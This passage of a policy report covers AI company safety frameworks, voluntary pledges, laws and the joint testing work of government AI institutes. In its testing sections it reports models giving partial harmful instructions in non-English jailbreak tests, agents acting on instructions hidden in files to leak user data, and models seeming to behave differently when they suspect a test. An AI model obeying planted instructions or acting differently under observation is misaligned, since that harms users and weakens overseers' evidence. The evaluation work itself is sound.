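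Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere's lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 per cent, the overall score a company would get if it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve had written down for each criterion.

| Area of risk management | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
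| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The companies were weakest on basic points. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most scored near zero on looking for previously unidentified risks. Companies typically addressed loss of control over AI systems by describing research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply.

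Governance had the largest gap between the median and the peer ceiling. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Many companies also qualified major decisions, such as pausing development, with "may consider" or "as appropriate", and did not make clear who had the final say.

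Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and a nuclear operator's standards are a severe test for it. The peer ceiling partly addresses that objection, because a company could score 54 per cent using only commitments that at least one competitor has already put in writing. The method is also limited because it assesses documents rather than conduct, so a careful company with a thin framework would score badly. It measures whether commitments are present more than how good they are, and the scoring depends on judgement.

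### Why the compliance rates differ

A week after the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025), an AI industry watchdog, published its own review of the sixteen original signatories. It found that ten had failed to fulfil every component of the pledge in public. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-minus.

These results are compatible with METR's, though they look much worse. On METR's list, ten of the original sixteen companies had published a framework. The other six are probably the companies with an F. The remaining four failures would then be companies whose published document left something out. The Midas Project criticised Meta and xAI by name, among others.

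| Question | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Has the company published a framework? | METR, December 2025 | 12 of 20 signatories |
| Had it fulfilled every component of the pledge? | The Midas Project, February 2025 | 6 of the 16 original signatories |
| Does its framework have conditions for halting both development and deployment? | METR, December 2025 | 6 of 20 signatories |
| How close is its framework to good practice in high-risk industries? | Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | Median 18% among 12 companies |

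Anyone can check whether a company published a framework, but this measure counts a short document full of qualifications the same as a detailed one. The Midas Project asked a harder question, and its answers depend partly on how it read a loosely worded pledge. SaferAI scored companies against the standards of the nuclear industry, which no company promised in Seoul to meet, so its scores are not a compliance rate. It would be fair to say both that 60 per cent of signatories published a framework and that almost none of those frameworks would let an outsider work out when the company will stop.

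No official body monitored the pledges or decided what counted as a sufficient framework, which made this confusion worse. The companies therefore assessed themselves, and nonprofits assessed them too. OpenAI (2025), for instance, issued a progress report on its Bletchley and Seoul commitments three days before the Paris summit and cited the framework it had published in 2023.

Companies often follow through unevenly on pledges of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments by AI companies. It found that the companies did most to label AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and least to protect model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model.

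### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic scored highest in both reviews, but it has since rewritten the policy that earned those scores. METR's *Published company policies* dates version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to February 2026 and lists four later revisions. The new version is built around safety roadmaps and risk reports, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

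It also dropped the company's pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The implied reason is that if a company stops while a close rival continues, the rival builds the dangerous model anyway and the company that stopped has less influence over what happens next.

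The argument has some force when one company acts alone, but the Seoul pledge was meant to address this problem. Sixteen rivals jointly promised that each would stop at an intolerable risk, so in principle none had to fear stopping alone. But each company set its own thresholds, fewer than half had both halting conditions in writing, and nobody could confirm that a competitor would keep its word. Anthropic therefore had little reason to rely on the others.

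Whether version 3.0 breaks the Seoul commitment is debatable. A company that continues past its thresholds because a rival is close behind would seem to break the promise not to develop such a model. But signatories may change their approach if they publicly explain why, and no institution has the authority to decide when such a change breaks the commitment.

Before Anthropic's rewrite, Stelling and colleagues had already noticed that some companies had weakened their commitments in earlier revisions without a clear justification, and that several measured a model's risk against what competitors had already released. If every company measures risk this way, standards can fall across the industry without any one company appearing to lower them.

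The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. It also found that the frameworks have "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The institute, an advocacy group on AI risk, praised Anthropic's comparatively detailed framework and its commitment to outside audits, but urged the company to reverse the changes it made in version 3.0.

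### The New Delhi commitments

Companies at the New Delhi summit in the same month made the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a two-part pledge that concerns the use of AI more than its dangers. According to The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory* (2026), the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket.

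The companies promised to publish, before the Geneva summit, anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems. The Indian government hopes the data will help officials understand AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*. They also promised to improve how they test their models in different languages and cultural settings.

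The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Fortune it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and he hoped they would lead to binding agreements between governments. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that participants had urgently discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but that none of these topics appeared in the official outcome.

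The language commitment matters for safety because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language its developers rarely used in safety training. An attacker can also hide instructions in foreign-language text on a web page that an AI agent will read. Most multilingual safety tests cover only 10 to 20 of the world's 7,000 or more languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body.

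The brief cites the New Delhi commitment and gives practical advice on carrying it out, such as testing a set of priority languages in depth, setting a minimum safety standard for the rest, and employing native speakers who also know the technical subject. This is early work on implementation, and it does not show that any signatory has changed its tests. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcomed the commitment as the product of years of research and advocacy but noted that it is not binding.

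The New Delhi commitments combine features of both earlier schemes. They set a deadline for the usage data, as the Seoul pledge did for frameworks, and The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through channels such as the G7's questionnaire.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7 published its code of conduct with no way to find out who followed it. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to develop ways to monitor voluntary use of the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). After a pilot, the OECD opened its reporting framework on 7 February 2025.

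The original questionnaire covered seven subjects, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*:

- how the organisation identifies risks
- information security
- transparency
- governance
- ways to authenticate content
- research on AI safety
- work that advances human and global interests

An organisation describes its practices under each heading. It does not have to meet any particular standard, and it may update its report every year.

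Reporting under the G7 code follows a pledge-and-review design but includes very little review. The OECD does not review, screen or verify reports before publishing them, and each organisation is responsible for the accuracy of its own. Participants appear on the OECD's website under a Hiroshima "brand", but the OECD warns that this neither endorses their practices nor certifies that they comply with the code.

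Thirteen companies promised to take part when the OECD's reporting framework was launched, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese firms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). All thirteen had reported by the end of October 2025, although Amazon did so about six months after the rest. That is a much better record than the Seoul signatories have, but the task was also much easier, because a company can fill in a questionnaire without deciding what would make it stop developing or deploying a model.

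The first reports came from 19 organisations, as the OECD announced in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. By the end of the year, 25 organisations had reported, including a telecommunications company in Canada and a preparatory school in South Korea.

In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the reporting form, which is simpler and has separate questions for organisations that develop models, build applications or only use AI. It also has new questions about newer technology such as AI agents. The OECD wanted more small and medium-sized businesses to take part. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete the new form.

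By 19 November 2026 the OECD had published 35 reports for the year. The reporting organisations included Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and many small French and Japanese firms. Only about 20 of those that had pledged in May had reported by then, and Amazon and Mistral AI had not yet done so. They were not strictly late, because the OECD accepts reports at any time. However, it set 1 September as the cut-off for its next analysis, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

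At least fifteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 did so again in 2026, which is respectable for a voluntary scheme that asks for yearly updates. The larger weakness is that Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which all signed the Seoul commitments, have no published reports, and neither does any Chinese organisation. The scheme has grown mostly among companies that use AI or build small products with it, although the G7 wrote its code for developers of the most advanced systems.

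### What the reports are worth

The OECD's September 2025 analysis of the first round of company reports found that many organisations were using increasingly sophisticated methods to evaluate their systems, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). This finding is based on the organisations' own descriptions, so it is better evidence of what they want the public to know than of how they evaluate their systems.

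A more critical assessment, summarised by Observatorio Global UDLAP, found that some organisations marked questions "not applicable" because the subject fell outside their role, and that readers had trouble comparing the open-ended answers. It recommended tighter guidance and worked examples. The separate questions in version 2.0 should help with the first problem, but they may make it harder to compare different kinds of organisation.

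Participants did report some benefits inside their organisations, including clearer responsibilities and a stronger culture of managing risk. If that is accurate, the questionnaire may change behaviour even though nobody verifies the answers, because someone has to find out what the company does before describing it. However, the evidence is thin because it again relies on self-reporting.

The Hiroshima scheme is better at collecting information than the Seoul pledge, but it places weaker demands on companies. It will produce new reports each year, so researchers can see whether a company's account changes. The Seoul signatories set only one deadline, which passed in February 2025. Under a combined design, companies would answer the Seoul questions about thresholds and stopping conditions every year, and someone would have the authority to challenge their answers.

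### From pledge to law

Legal rules now provide part of what the Seoul pledge lacked. Stelling and colleagues describe two sets of rules that require or rely on safety frameworks.

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing a Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. For example, the framework must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This is more demanding than the Seoul text, in which companies promised to set thresholds but could define them almost however they liked.

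California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, and must cover models that the company uses only internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

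New York's RAISE Act, which also applies to frontier models, will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The practices in the Seoul pledge later appeared in these laws, but that does not show that the pledge caused them. Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks before the summit, so legislators could have copied the idea from the companies, or from METR, which had promoted it since 2023. The European Commission had also proposed the AI Act in 2021, before any of the summits, although the detailed Code of Practice came later.

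The pledge helped increase the number of companies with frameworks from four to twelve in six months, which probably made a legal requirement easier to propose. As Stelling and colleagues point out, when one company adopts a measure, others find it harder to call the measure impractical. Stronger evidence that the pledge influenced the laws would have to come from the people who drafted them, such as records showing that they relied on the Seoul text.

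There is less evidence that the Hiroshima reports have influenced the law. The OECD warns that taking part does not count as compliance with any other set of rules.

Law now seems to influence company policy more than the reverse. Consistent with this, the Future of Life Institute found that five leading developers expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached, and no new frameworks appeared between March and December 2025, after the Seoul deadline had passed.

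The voluntary origins of the Californian approach also weaken it. If a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, its lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague, and vagueness was already the main fault reviewers found. Requiring companies to follow their own policies also would not necessarily prevent a change like Anthropic's, since a company can try to remove a promise from its policy before breaking it.

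## The network of government AI testing institutes

Several governments have set up technical offices that test advanced AI models, so that officials do not have to rely only on what companies report. Most of these offices began as "AI safety institutes". Nine countries and the European Union have linked theirs in a network, which ran its first joint test in late 2024 and published its first guidance on testing methods in July 2026. The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when it took its current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

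### What an institute does

The United Kingdom and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023, and Japan established one in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes these three as technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their central activity is evaluation, or giving a model a set of tasks to find out what it can do and how it behaves. An evaluator might check whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in software. The institutes also do research, contribute to standards and work with their counterparts abroad.

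The EU AI Office does similar testing but is also a regulator, with duties under the AI Act that go well beyond safety research. Resources also vary widely. In October 2024 the British institute had about £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and around a dozen staff.

The other large difference between institutes is their access to models. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International* (Thurnherr, 2025) points out that the British and American institutes get information more directly because they have leading AI companies in their own jurisdictions. In November 2024, *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) reported that the two had jointly tested a model from Anthropic. But an institute without legal powers depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests, as the British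 one found when developers were slow to keep their Bletchley promises. According to Araujo and colleagues, some critics also worry that close relations with industry could affect an institute's impartiality.

### The ten members

The network began with ten members, and the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (July 2026) lists the same ten. The funding figures below are from Araujo and colleagues (October 2024), so they show starting levels.

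| Member | Institute or office | Funding reported in October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Not among the institutes listed |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million |
| European Union | EU AI Office | €46.5 million to set it up |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | Unclear |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Unclear |
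| Kenya | Government office | Not among the institutes listed |
| South Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | Not among the institutes listed |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | $37 million to set up its parent centre in 2022 |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, formerly AI Safety Institute | £100 million until 2030 |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly US AI Safety Institute | $10 million for 2024/25 |

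No published rule explains why these ten members were chosen. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, issued a fact sheet for the launch, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, which simply names the "initial members".

The network's members are nearly the same as the signatories of the Seoul Statement of Intent on AI safety science, which ten countries and the EU adopted in May 2024. Nine of the eleven signatories joined. Germany and Italy did not, perhaps because the EU AI Office already covers them, though France has its own seat. Kenya is the only member that had not signed the statement.

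Having an institute cannot have been a strict condition of membership either. Araujo and colleagues found such bodies in only seven jurisdictions shortly before the launch, and three members, Australia, Kenya and South Korea, were not among them. The founding text allowed for this by referring to "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices". In practice, membership seems to have been offered to governments that already worked together, plus one African country.

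### From San Francisco to Seoul

The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, and the American institute chaired it. Company staff, academics and scientists from governments outside the network also attended.

The members adopted a short text, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024), with four priorities: research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, common best practices for testing, shared approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Nearly every promise is qualified. Members "plan" or "intend" to do things, and they will share research and domestic test results "as appropriate". By the measures used for legal texts, the statement is low on obligation, precision and delegation.

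At the network's launch, governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, such as fake images and voice impersonation. The members also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Few people would dispute these criteria, but they are hard to apply without more detail.

The network has since met alongside larger events. Members presented a second joint test in Paris in February 2025 and a third in Vancouver that July. In San Diego in December 2025, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, they confirmed the network's new name and made the United Kingdom its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. They met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside another research conference,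 as they completed their first guidance document.

### Three institutes test the same model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint testing exercise. They deliberately tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on easy public benchmarks that strong models had probably already mastered. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) explained that they wanted to know whether three competent teams would get the same result.

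The three teams' scores did not all match, even on grade-school mathematics. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but Singapore's score was 6.5 percentage points lower than the American one.

| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K), per cent correct | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
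| Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0), F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The teams exchanged code and output logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in the limits they had set on the length of the model's reasoning. Once they had aligned both, the largest gap between any two institutes was 1.6 points.

The reading test includes questions that the passage does not answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. Its score, F1, combines two measures of accuracy. The British and American results on this test differed by more than nine points because the American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two teams gave basic instructions. Neither approach is wrong, since the basic instructions show roughly what an ordinary user would get and the refined ones come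 closer to the most the model can do.

Gaps like these complicate regulation by threshold. If a company promises to add safeguards when a model scores 80 on some dangerous task, one institute could find the model safely below that score and another could find it above, even though both tested the same model with the same questions.

The American institute also ran a general-knowledge test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were in English for every language, which may have lowered the non-English scores. Members concluded that they needed native speakers.

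### Ten languages

Singapore and Japan led the main part of the second exercise, which tested whether a model's safeguards still work when the user does not write in English. The testers started with about 700 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and "jailbreaking", meaning attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. They produced more than 6,000 translations into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, though some prompts were translated into only some of these languages.

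Singapore ran the prompts on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model marked each response as acceptable or not. Speakers of each language at the institutes then marked the responses too, and their marks overrode the model's where the two differed. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, but within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, a model sometimes opened with a warning and then gave some of the harmful instructions.

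These figures are tentative because they come from a single run and most languages had few reviewers, who occasionally changed their minds when they saw the same prompt twice. The lessons about method are more reliable. A literal translation can spoil a test, for example by leaving English names in a Japanese question, and people need to check an automated judge's decisions, especially when a response mixes refusal with help.

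The United Kingdom led a smaller part on cybersecurity. It ran Mistral Large ten times on each of 40 hacking challenges in English and Korean, for 800 attempts, and ten times on each of 13,000 prompts from a French internal test, for 130,000. In the first exercise, the three teams had to work out afterwards why their numbers differed. This time the members agreed on their prompts beforehand and all used Inspect, the British institute's open testing software, which made review faster, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

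### Testing agents

The third exercise, published in July 2025, was the largest. It dealt with AI agents, which are models that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the part on cybersecurity.

For the first part, testers gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as an instruction hidden in a file to send the user's data to a stranger. The rest were innocent but risky, such as posting a batch of tweets when one contains a password.

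*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an average pass rate of about 46 per cent for the larger model and 23 per cent for the smaller one. The best results in the second exercise had reached about 99 per cent. The scoring explains part of the fall, and the two exercises also used different models and subjects. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not work the tools, and in English about 30 per cent of harmless tasks ended in such technical failures. A low pass rate can therefore reflect incompetence as well as unsafe behaviour.

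Two judge models disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases on average, and were usually more lenient. When one task told an agent to move money from stolen accounts, judge models classed it as harmless. Some agents also seemed to realise the situation was artificial. One completed a task to create a fake identity and apply for a US Social Security number, then advised the user to run such simulations responsibly. If a model behaves differently because it suspects a test, the result is weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

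In the cybersecurity part, the British, EU and Australian offices ran two open models on 40 professional-level hacking challenges and 79 easier tasks. They changed one setting at a time to find out which ones mattered:

- The choice of test had by far the largest effect on the success rate.
- Changing the agent's instructions, or taking away one of its tools, made no significant difference.
- Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes.
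- Repeating each task reduced the uncertainty for about five attempts, after which more attempts added little.
- Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, hurt one model and not the other.

The published accounts disagree on that last point. Seah and colleagues found that the model labelled E suffered, whereas the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* names model F. The full report is more likely to be right, since two separate analyses in it agree.

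These findings apply to two models from mid-2025 or earlier. The British institute warned that more capable models might benefit from a larger token budget, in which case tests with a low limit would understate their abilities.

In 2026, the Singapore and South Korean institutes ran their own joint test for data leaks by agents during routine use (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026). They were following up on an earlier result, in which agents had mishandled sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them.

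The three network exercises were valuable for what the testers learned from them. None of them decided whether a model was fit for release, and the reports state that this was not their purpose.

### The first guidance

Members wrote up some of those lessons in two stages. In February 2026 they published eight points of agreement from San Diego in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Most are general, such as having a clear objective, reporting methods openly, including estimates of uncertainty and considering different languages.

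*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the July guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is much more practical. It is for outside evaluators who use existing question sets and automatic scoring to test models for businesses and governments. Under the guidance, evaluators first decide what to measure and check that the chosen test measures it. They then design the procedure, write the code, start with small trial runs, keep full logs and look for errors.

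Its most specific advice concerns a problem from the first exercise. An evaluator who keeps adjusting the instructions until the model does well should not report the score from the same questions, because the instructions have been tuned to them. The guidance suggests splitting the questions into three separate sets. With 100 questions, an evaluator might use 4 for early exploration, 72 for adjusting the instructions and 24, unseen until the end, for the reported score. These proportions are a rule of thumb, because the number of questions in each set matters more than the percentage.

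Evaluators should also compare a sample of the automatic judge's scores with human scores, and watch for cheating, such as models searching for the answers online. If a model's output mentions that it is being tested, they should note this in the report.

The document does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, or studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. It refers readers elsewhere for agents, although the network's largest exercise was about them. It also gives no guidance on interpreting results, one of the four areas the members had chosen in San Francisco. Two evaluators who follow the document should get more similar scores, but they could still disagree about whether a score is worrying.

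In February the members had named five open questions:

- Should an evaluation start from a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm?
- What should an evaluator with limited money and time do first?
- Which information should evaluators publish?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should evaluators test a complete AI system, such as a customer-service application, rather than the model inside it?

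Individual institutes have since offered answers to three of these questions. France advised evaluators to start from the decision a test will inform and to run light tests first. Singapore wrote about complete systems, and Canada about disclosure. Each post gives only one member's view, and the July guidance still leaves the question of priorities open. The network plans to work on agents next.

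There is little evidence so far of who uses this work. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the guidance on a government site on 24 July 2026, in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*. The Frontier Model Forum's brief on multilingual testing cites the report on the ten-language exercise. These are signs of attention, but they don't show that any evaluator has changed its practice.

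### What institutes can tell one another

The joint exercises used open models and public tests, which contain few secrets, so members did not have to face the hardest question about cooperation, which is whether to share sensitive information. The British and American institutes may hold test results on unreleased models, details of a company's technology, and methods for drawing out dangerous abilities. This material would be the most useful to other members and the most damaging if leaked.

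If an institute discovered a way of phrasing questions that made a model give accurate help with a pathogen, nine other offices could use the method to test models in their own countries. But if the method leaked, someone who wanted the pathogen could use it too.

Company trust is a second obstacle. Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, argues that developers may stop sharing their secrets if these are passed on too widely, and an institute with no power to compel disclosure could then do little. But if institutes kept everything secret, they would repeat each other's work, companies would face conflicting expectations, and developers might move to countries with weaker standards.

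She proposes asking two questions about any information that would be useful to share. Could it be a company's property? If it leaked, could it help someone build more capable systems or threaten national security? The institute should share the information if both answers are clearly no, while a clear yes to either is a reason to hold it back. Uncertain cases need individual decisions.

| Tier | Examples | What the British and American institutes should do |
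|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Lessons on running an institute, evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Share with the network by default |
| "Gray area" | Early research, risk forecasts, detailed test methods, test results once a model is on the market | Decide case by case |
| "High trust" | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Keep from the network for now, but perhaps share with a close ally |

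Information can change tiers over time. Pre-release test results belong in the top tier until the company launches the model, and in the middle tier afterwards. This protects the company, but the other members learn of a danger only after the public has the model.

The network's record fits the scheme fairly well. Members have mostly exchanged software, translated prompts and lessons about method. France went a little further by letting the British run its internal cybersecurity test. The US and UK, which are close allies, tested Anthropic's model jointly, which is consistent with the top tier.

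The proposal's weakness is its broad categories. A one-line result ("the model failed our biology test") and a hundred-page log count as the same kind of information, although the one-line result is almost useless to an attacker. Thurnherr accepts that the categories need dividing further, and that the balance would change if institutes gained the power to demand information from companies.

The Canadian institute reached a similar position on what evaluators should make public. Its paper *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), argues for enough detail for readers to understand and trust a result. According to the British institute's summary, evaluators should still withhold test questions on weapons and hacking, along with methods for getting past safeguards.

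### Why "safety" left the name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name in 2025 (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*, 2025), after the British and American institutes had done the same earlier that year. Its purpose changed as well. In 2024 the members spoke of understanding the risks of advanced AI and suggesting ways to reduce them. Since December 2025 they have described their aim as measuring and evaluating what AI can do, and the British government's announcement emphasizes public trust and adoption more than danger.

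A second reading is that the members narrowed the subject to keep the United States involved. American participation had been fading. The US institute chaired the network and helped lead the first exercise. But it was not a participant in the ten-language tests, contributing only to the cybersecurity analysis, and it took no part in the third exercise, although the testers used code it had written. In December 2025, CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and the guidance that followed builds explicitly on a NIST draft.

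American officials now present the network as their own achievement. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI with founding it and says the United States takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". The US administration, which had refused to sign the Paris summit statement, could defend a network for measurement science more easily than one for AI safety.

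The second reading explains the timing better, but it is an inference. No member has said publicly that the US government made the new name a condition of CAISI's return, and CAISI might have returned anyway because it was writing its own testing guidance.

The two readings are also compatible, since the members may have narrowed the subject to keep the Americans in the network. They gave up mostly ambition, since their joint exercises had been about method from the beginning, and the first used school mathematics. But the second and third exercises tested for harmful behaviour, while the first guidance under the new name is largely about capabilities. If the promised work on agents also leaves out safeguards and harmful behaviour, the case for calling the change a retreat will be much stronger.

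### Technical standards and China's absence

The network's guidance is not binding, but it could gain legal force by becoming a technical standard that laws refer to. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already requires companies to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible, but it does not specify every detail of how to do so.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) argues that the institutes are well placed to help develop such standards because they combine technical staff with government backing. International AI standards usually go through a joint committee of two standards bodies, ISO and IEC. The committee's wide membership, which includes Brazil and Egypt, gives it broad legitimacy, but it works slowly for a field like AI, typically revising a standard every five years.

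Fort compares that committee with two smaller groups. The Seoul signatories could move fast and have the expertise, but other countries would have less reason to accept their standards. A group built around the United States and China would fall between the committee and the Seoul signatories on speed and legitimacy. It might agree on basic matters such as how to respond to an AI incident, though probably not on how much risk is acceptable.

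The network is close to the first of these groups. China has never been a member and was not part of the Seoul Statement of Intent, from which the network grew. Its absence also shows in the tests, where Australia ran the second set of Mandarin trials.

China also had no obvious institute to send. In 2024 several Chinese organisations formed the Chinese AI Safety Network, but Araujo and colleagues found few government links, no Chinese-language website and no clear sign that its listed projects were joint work. A more prominent body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, followed in February 2025 as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. Like the network, it groups existing organisations, whereas the British and American institutes are single government offices.

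A Chinese office could probably meet the network's loose entry rule, since three founding members had no listed institute a month earlier. The larger barrier is political, because Chinese membership is very unlikely as long as CAISI takes part to counter authoritarian influence. The US and Chinese governments would then have to compare testing practices elsewhere.

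## The United Nations dialogue and two scientific panels

Every state may attend the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, so the United States and China can both take part. The General Assembly created the Dialogue in August 2025, together with a panel of 40 experts who present a scientific report to it each year. The International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit, already covered some of the same topics, so governments now receive two international assessments of AI.

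### What resolution 79/325 created

World leaders promised both bodies in the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that they adopted in September 2024. Spain and Costa Rica then led almost a year of talks on the details. The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025.

States agreed in the UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) to hold the Dialogue every year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups may take part. The agenda can include safe and trustworthy AI, gaps in capacity, social and economic effects, the compatibility of national rules, human rights, human oversight, and open-source software and models. Participants discuss cooperation and share good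 practice, but they cannot adopt rules or examine what any state does.

For each Dialogue, the President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and draft a summary afterwards.

The scientific panel must write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, and it may add shorter briefs on particular subjects. It assesses existing research and does not test AI models itself. The Secretary-General chose 40 people after an open call that drew more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026), and the General Assembly appointed them for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their independence. The members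 come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States.

Neither body received a budget of its own. The Secretary-General must provide staff "within existing resources", and states, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions as long as these are public. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists four donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropic funder. The secretariat acknowledges in the report that the panel could not have done its work without them. Publishing the donors' names lets outsiders look for undue influence, but a panel with four donors would struggle if two of them stopped contributing.

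### The exclusion of military AI

The resolution and the activities of both bodies are "limited to the non-military domain". Negotiators strengthened this limit over successive drafts. An early UN General Assembly draft mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Global Digital Compact. A June 2025 draft applied the limit to the resolution itself, and the 17 July draft extended it to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue.

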